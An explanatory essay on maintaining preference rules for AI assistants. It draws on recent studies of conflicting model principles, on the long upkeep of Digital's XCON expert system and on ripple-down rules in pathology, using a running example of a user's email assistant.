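Two studies from 2025 looked at conflicts in longer lists of principles for chatbots. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the legal idea of discretion, a judge's freedom to decide when the law does not settle a case. They applied 21 principles to two safety-related datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in roughly 15 to 20 percent of the pairs of answers. In the rest, either all the principles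 that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

Even when the principles did not conflict, people chose against them 28.9 percent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 percent in the other. Nobody had asked people to follow these 21 principles, and the list may have left out something they cared about. GPT-4o chose against the principles less than 1 percent of the time, but it had also judged which answer they favoured, so its low rate mostly reflects consistency with its own judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose against them 9.3 percent of the time in the first dataset and 6.9 percent in the second.

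Buyl and colleagues also show how to infer priorities from choices. For two principles $c$ and $c'$, they take the pairs on which the two conflict and calculate how often the person sides with $c$. They then give each principle a weight $w$, chosen so that

$$\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

comes as close as possible to that proportion, where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. If Ruth had picked the longer, explained draft in 9 of 12 conflicts with her word limit, the assistant could infer that explanations usually matter more to her. It would need enough conflicts to learn from, and a single weight for each rule would miss exceptions.

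In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts by generating more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user asked for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. More than 70,000 of the requests produced substantially different behaviour across most of the twelve models tested.

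Some of that variation is unsurprising, since the models came from four companies with different aims. The more relevant test used five OpenAI models and the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Three language models, including one of the five under test, read the whole document and judged whether each answer complied. Any two of these judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the principles differently.

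The judges, by majority vote, found a problem with all five models' answers in 9.7 percent of the requests on which the models differed most and 0.7 percent of those on which they differed least. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to principles in the Model Spec that were ambiguous or contradicted each other. The requests were deliberately difficult and the models are no longer current, so these rates don't predict how often an assistant would fail with ordinary emails. But the Model Spec is far more detailed than Ruth's list, and capable models still interpreted it differently.

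Another approach is to write the priorities down. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) tests models with constitutions that state priorities, reversing one at a time. The longest constitution has ten principles, twelve priority rules and four rules for special conditions. Writing priorities becomes laborious as a list grows, because $n$ rules form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that can conflict. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and the 30 rules in Clifford and colleagues' lists form 435. Ruth's three rules form only three pairs, and she could settle the conflict that matters here by adding "even if the reply goes over 100 words" to her rule about refusals.

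For conflicts Ruth hasn't thought of, the assistant could apply her rules in two ways and ask her only when the results differ. Clifford and colleagues similarly suggest flagging choices that depend on which executor applies the rules, so that people can revise them. If Ruth's rules were like theirs, the assistant would ask her about roughly one choice in five, which is probably too many. But her answers could become priorities or exceptions, and the assistant should ask less often as she adds them.

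## Can a preference rule set be kept up to date?

Each exception Ruth adds makes her list longer, and somebody has to keep it correct. Gill's survey found that a bad handover from development to maintenance helped end some expert systems that worked. One of the fullest accounts of upkeep is about R1, later renamed XCON, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. The company, however, kept this program and profited from it.

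### How R1 grew

Digital let customers choose from several hundred components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. R1 took a customer's order, added or replaced parts to make it complete and consistent, and drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital had already failed three times to automate this job with conventional programs.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version of R1. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) reports that this prototype took three person-months, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge R1 needed. By the end of September 1979, R1 had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

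Six experts then checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital put R1 into regular use in January 1980 and expected it soon to get at least 90 percent of orders right. Instead, between May and the end of the year, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes were spread fairly evenly over five groups:

- The database described a component wrongly.
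- A rule was wrong.
- A rule was missing.
- Somebody had entered the order wrongly.
- R1 was right, and the person reporting the problem had misunderstood.

If the split was even, the rules were at fault in about 16 percent of orders. McDermott explained that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so its knowledge was still very incomplete.

One complaint concerned R1's practice of adding any necessary part that an order lacked, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. The plant assembled what it could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams were no use for assembling about a fifth of the orders. The developers changed R1 to configure these orders a second time, leaving out any component that depended on a missing part.

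Requests like this accounted for most of R1's growth in the second half of 1980. A rewrite had cut it to about 500 rules, and by the end of the year it had about 850. Only about 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 let R1 handle incomplete orders, follow special instructions from large customers and plan where the cabinets would stand in a room.

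By 1986, Bobrow and colleagues put the total at about 3,500 rules and the effort since the first prototype at over 50 person-years. They also give the reasons for adding some 2,500 of those rules:

| Reason for adding rules | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| **Major refinements to existing knowledge** | just under 40% | just under 1,000 |
| **Minor refinements to improve the output** | 10% | 250 |
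| **New types of computer** | 35% | 875 |
| **A wider task, such as laying out cables** | 15% | 375 |

About half the additions to R1 improved what it already did, and the other half extended it. So R1 would have needed a lot of maintenance even if Digital had never released another computer. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites a similar report by Paul Compton about another expert system, which always seemed to need one more important change. Menzies concludes that a rule base may never stop needing changes, even if its subject stops changing.

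XCON's subject matter also kept changing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had reached 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day.

### Why each change became harder

A list of 30 preference rules has 435 pairs that could interact. For XCON the number was

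$$\frac{6{,}200 \times 6{,}199}{2} \approx 19.2 \text{ million}.$$

If half of XCON's rules change in a year, about 14.4 million pairs of rules contain at least one changed rule. An engineer had to check fewer pairs than that, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask and the two rules in most pairs could never apply at the same time. But the engineer had to understand the rule base fairly well to know which pairs to ignore.

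At first R1 was easy to extend. McDermott reports that the changes for incomplete orders and for special customers left the existing rules almost untouched. R1 was written in OPS, which applies the more specific rule when two rules match, and it relied heavily on this feature. An engineer could therefore add a rule for a special case, and OPS would apply it instead of the general rule.

This convenience probably made later changes harder. Each special rule narrows the set of cases that the general rule decides without changing the general rule's text, so an engineer has to find all the special rules to know what a change to the general one will affect. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, make the broader point that the consequences of changing rules are not separate, even though the rules look like separate pieces.

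The rules were also hard to understand individually. According to Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, a major difficulty is that large rule bases usually don't specify what each rule is for. McDermott prints a rule from R1 that has eight conditions, including the type of module R1 is placing, the number of free slots and the electrical load. Its only action is to start checking for panel space. Each condition is clear enough, but the rule doesn't include the reason R1 should check the panel at that moment.

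McDermott's group had already rewritten R1 in early 1980, when a new version of OPS appeared. The work took about four person-months and reduced the program from 750 rules to 500, although the rewritten program could do more. The new design made about 150 rules unnecessary. The developers eliminated another 150 by removing repetition, replacing several narrow rules with a general one, or finding simpler ways of doing things. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit was unavoidable but tended to produce a convoluted rule base, and he expected R1 to need rewriting again.

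Yen and colleagues call the maintenance of XCON, Digital's expert system, a "nightmare" and say it led the company to develop a new rule-based language, RIME. Bachant (1988) describes RIME as a programming methodology that helps knowledge engineers design an expert system. She observes that people understood XCON's task well enough to use the program every day, but not well enough to design a tool that could acquire knowledge for it.

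Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), trace one of the techniques to Bachant's work. Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the developers divided the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise. Digital was still writing the new version, XCON-in-RIME, when Soloway and colleagues assessed it, so their paper could consider how much easier the system might be to maintain but could not report how much work RIME eventually saved.

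### Why Digital kept paying

Bobrow and colleagues describe XCON's upkeep as expensive but very worthwhile. By 1986 the program configured over 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 computers. Customers paid only once their machines were working, so a missing part delayed payment as well as delivery. The configurations were also more uniform than those people had produced, which let Digital tune its factory to them. The employees who used to configure every order by hand could concentrate on the interesting ones.

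*Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, reports that the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and saved an estimated $25 million a year. That estimate is rough, but even at a generous $200,000 per person-year, 50 person-years would have cost $10 million, less than half of one year's saving.

Digital also had enough orders to justify writing and maintaining rules for quite unusual cases. A rule that applied to one order in a thousand would have been used about 80 times by 1986.

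### Attaching exceptions

Another group tried to make each change easier. GARVAN-ES1, which went into routine use in 1984, added comments to thyroid test reports at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. It interpreted about 6,000 reports a year with some 650 rules. It became hard to maintain when it was only about a tenth of XCON's size, and Compton and a colleague, Bob Jansen, responded with a method called ripple-down rules.

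Compton and Jansen's approach came from watching the institute's experts. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) summarises their argument that experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification fits the particular case in front of them. A rule that an expert states in an interview is therefore likely to fail in other cases. Compton and Jansen decided to collect justifications one case at a time and to keep each one attached to its case.

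In the simplest version, the method works like this:

1. The rule base starts with a default conclusion, usually the most common one, such as "nothing abnormal".
2. For each new case, the program finds the first rule that applies and then tests that rule's exceptions in order. If an exception applies, the program moves to it and tests its exceptions in turn. The last rule that applied supplies the conclusion.
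3. An expert reviews the conclusion. If it is right, nothing changes.
4. If it is wrong, the program displays the new case beside the old case that prompted the responsible rule.
5. The expert gives the right conclusion and picks at least one feature that distinguishes the new case from the old one.
6. The program attaches this as an exception to the responsible rule and stores the new case with it. The old rule stays as it was.

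Gaines and Compton give an example from the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1. One rule gave diagnosis 32 when two measures of thyroid hormone were low, with an exception that gave diagnosis 11 when TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, was high. A new patient met all these conditions, but the right diagnosis was 15. The program compared this patient with the one who had prompted the exception. Three relevant entries differed, including that only the new patient was recorded as sick. The expert chose sickness, and the program attached a further exception that gave diagnosis 15 if the patient was sick.

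The new exception can change the conclusion only for patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11 from that one rule, so the expert can ignore the other 500 or so rules. If the expert had edited the old rule directly, any patient who no longer met its conditions would have passed to other rules, and the expert would have had to check those too.

Step 5 also asks much less of the expert than an interview does. Nisbett and Wilson found that people often misreport the causes of their own judgements. In step 5, sickness only has to distinguish the two patients, so the expert doesn't have to know whether it really led to the diagnosis.

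The method limits the damage from a bad rule but can't prevent it. For example, some sick patients might still need diagnosis 11. The comparison with one earlier patient, who wasn't sick, couldn't reveal this, so these patients would be misdiagnosed until somebody added another exception. Rules can also become odd. In Richards's invented set of rules about animals, a leopard is anything with black spots. After a spotted toad turns up, the rule changes to anything with black spots that doesn't have short back legs.

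### Did ripple-down rules work?

Rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 reduced its 650 rules to about 550 simpler ones. Gaines and Compton report that the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour, a fortyfold increase assuming an eight-hour day. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage because the developers were rebuilding a system that had been in use for years, so they already had the cases, the diagnoses and a good idea of which features mattered. An exception that covers a few patients may also contain less knowledge than a rule in the old system.

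PEIRS was a better test because it was a new system. It interpreted pathology reports more generally and, according to Richards, was the first ripple-down rules program to go into routine use, in about 1990. Pathologists corrected it themselves as part of their normal work. A knowledge engineer might still help at the start, mainly by deciding how to describe the cases and training the expert.

The clearest figures come from a later commercial system, LabWizard. Richards reports that 14 laboratories had used it by 2009 to build about 100 rule bases and process around 30 million patient reports. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute on average, even in rule bases with thousands of rules. People close to the product supplied these figures, but the laboratories kept adding rules after the supplier began charging for each use, which suggests that they found the rules worth having.

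So a large set of rules need not run into the difficulty Digital had, although pathology was an easier setting. A pathologist has to read each report anyway and can judge it at once, while a mistake in a computer configuration might be found only at the assembly plant.

### Adding exceptions to Ruth's list

Ruth's assistant could borrow steps 4 and 5. Suppose it stores one of the shortened booking emails with the 100-word limit, and Ruth later doubles the length of its letter to the widow. The assistant could show her the booking email and ask what is different this time. If she answers "Somebody has died," that is enough to add an exception, and she doesn't have to explain how long emails should be in general.

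But the assistant can't guarantee that the exception will affect only the cases that used to fall under the word limit. A ripple-down program could, because it tested conditions in a fixed order. A language model usually reads the whole list at once, so a new sentence can influence any reply. Given an exception for deaths, it might also write a long reply to a club that cancels because its coach is ill. A ripple-down program would never have done that, though Ruth may or may not want it.

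Rerunning old cases, as the MYCIN group did after each change, offers some protection, but the results would be harder to interpret than MYCIN's. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, the same model repeated its verdict on a rule only about 80 percent of the time. If Ruth's assistant were as inconsistent, rerunning 20 old cases with an unchanged list would change about four verdicts. The assistant would have to run each case several times before attributing a change to the new rule.

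Rewriting a rule is riskier than attaching an exception. In an example from Hyk and Saisubramanian, CLIPR changed "Always prioritize healthy options, when available" into a rule about choosing healthy and cold drinks. Unless another rule covered food, the revision lost the preference for healthy snacks. CLIPR's check on revisions would catch this only if the recent decisions included a snack. A ripple-down program would have kept the general rule and added a condition for drinks.

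Small lists also avoid most of XCON's trouble with pairs of rules. A language model could examine every pair in a list of 30 rules and ask Ruth about any that seem to conflict. Wright and colleagues could check the configurator they built at AT&T more strictly, because its formal language let the software detect certain contradictions, some before the program ran. Rules in ordinary language can't be checked this way, so the model could overlook a conflict or report one that Ruth wouldn't recognise.

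A language model may overlook some of the rules in a long list. OPS tested every rule on every cycle, even when there were 6,000. If a language model followed each applicable rule 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all the rules in 94 percent of replies when three applied, but in only 55 percent when 30 did. The 98 percent is an assumption, and the real rate would depend on the model and might fall as the list grew. Giving the model only the rules relevant to the current email is safer. McDermott similarly grouped R1's rules by subtask.

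Ruth can at least read her list, but Menzies warns against assuming that people will quickly notice and fix mistakes just because the knowledge is in a convenient form. Her rule "Always explain a refusal" was easy to read, yet she noticed the problem with it only in a draft.

### When Ruth changes her mind

Compton and Jansen's method is well suited to adding a missing exception to a rule that is generally right, but less suited to handling a reversed preference. In the method's pure form, people never delete or edit a rule, although some versions let them cancel one by attaching an exception that always applies. If Ruth starts to like exclamation marks, she should simply delete the old rule.

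First, somebody has to notice the change. Digital's engineers knew that a new computer would require new rules, even if they couldn't control the date. At AT&T, where some products changed nearly as fast as Digital's, Wright and colleagues saw early notice from the designers as part of the solution. Some changes to Ruth's list would also come with notice, for instance if the hall's committee decided to stop giving reasons for refusals. A gradual change in taste comes without warning, and Ruth may not notice it herself.

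Hyk and Saisubramanian designed CLIPR's revisions to correct errors from the interview, and the same procedure may cope badly with a change of mind.

Suppose CLIPR has processed $m$ batches of decisions at a steady accuracy. The user then changes one preference, and accuracy falls to a lower steady level for the next $k$ batches. CLIPR considers intervening when the latest batch is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average of all batches so far. In this simple case, the distance in standard deviations is

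$$\frac{\mu - a}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}.$$

With nine good batches on record, the distance is 3 after the first bad batch, 2.1 after the second and 1.7 after the third. After the fourth it is exactly 1.5, and the test stops triggering. CLIPR then treats the lower accuracy as normal.

That leaves three chances to revise the rules, but the check on revisions makes each less likely to succeed because it covers every decision since the last accepted revision. If that revision was early on, most of those decisions reflect Ruth's old preference. Suppose 30 of the relevant decisions reflect her old preference and 10 reflect her new one. The outdated rule gets 30 right and the correct replacement gets 10, so CLIPR rejects the replacement. It would accept the replacement only once there were as many new decisions as old ones, and the test would have stopped triggering long before then.

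The calculation leaves out random variation, and a recent revision would make the change easier to accept. It shows that a regression test relies on old answers still being right, not that CLIPR fails at what Hyk and Saisubramanian designed it to do. That assumption was mostly safe for MYCIN, since the correct diagnosis of a past patient doesn't change when a physician's taste does.

Changing the rules after every correction would be a poor alternative because, as Hyk and Saisubramanian object, a single ambiguous or misleading response could overwrite rules that worked well. Ruth might add an exclamation mark to one email only because she is congratulating somebody. The assistant could give recent decisions more weight, but it would still have to guess how quickly her tastes change. It could also ask whether she has changed her mind or is making an exception. It could then decide whether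 to delete the rule or add a condition to it, and discard the old decisions that no longer count.

The instruction files that programmers write for coding agents can also go out of date, but many of the statements in them are not preferences. A file might state which command runs the tests or where the database code is. These statements become wrong when the software changes, as XCON's rules did when Digital's products changed, and a failed command may reveal the error. A line about how the programmer likes comments worded is more like one of Ruth's rules, and no command fails when it goes out of date.

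### Who fixes the rules?

Digital assigned people to keep XCON correct. It planned a group of 12 for the first year, including five to work on the program, three to collect data on components and three to work on how different departments would use XCON. The five programmers took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5. One engineer read each problem report, decided which of the five causes applied and passed the report to the right person.

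| | XCON | Ripple-down rules in pathology | Ruth's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who notices a mistake** | Staff at the assembly plants | The pathologist who reviews the report | Ruth, if she reads the draft; otherwise the recipient |
| **Who finds the cause** | An engineer in the support group | The program identifies the rule, and the pathologist finds the difference between the cases | The language model suggests a cause, and Ruth confirms it |
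| **Who changes the rules** | Trained programmers | The pathologist | The language model, with Ruth's approval |
| **Who gains from the repair** | Digital, on every similar order | The laboratory, on every similar report | Ruth, if a similar email comes up |

Ruth's position is most like the pathologist's. She sees the mistake, knows the right answer and can approve a repair herself, so her list avoids the delays that Digital's support group had to manage. But checking reports is part of a pathologist's job, whereas Ruth uses an assistant partly to avoid checking emails. If she stops reading the drafts, she has nobody like the assembly staff to notice the mistakes.

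Ruth's assistant could automatically detect some of the rules that need review. Richards describes a pathology system with a feature called credentials, which recorded how often each rule had fired and how often the pathologist had accepted the result. The assistant could keep the same two counts. A rule that Ruth overrides more and more often may be out of date, and one that hasn't applied for a year may not be worth keeping. The counts would be less reliable than in pathology, because it isn't always clear which rule influenced a language model's draft.

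A language model could also make the repairs, but it would need instructions about when to revise a rule. The knowledge people use to maintain a rule base needs maintenance too, which Menzies calls the recursive maintenance problem. In Ruth's case, the company that supplies the assistant would probably maintain those instructions, and its idea of a sensible revision may not match hers.

Even an easy repair may not be worth making. Suppose Ruth takes a minute to approve a new rule, as LabWizard's experts did, and the rule saves her ten seconds each time it applies. She recovers the minute on the sixth use. If she sends 1,000 emails a year and the rule applies to one in a thousand, that would take six years, and she may have changed her mind by then. Digital could justify rules for cases that rare because it had tens of thousands of orders. Ruth would often do better to correct the draft and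 leave the rules unchanged, unless she would hate to send the mistake even once.
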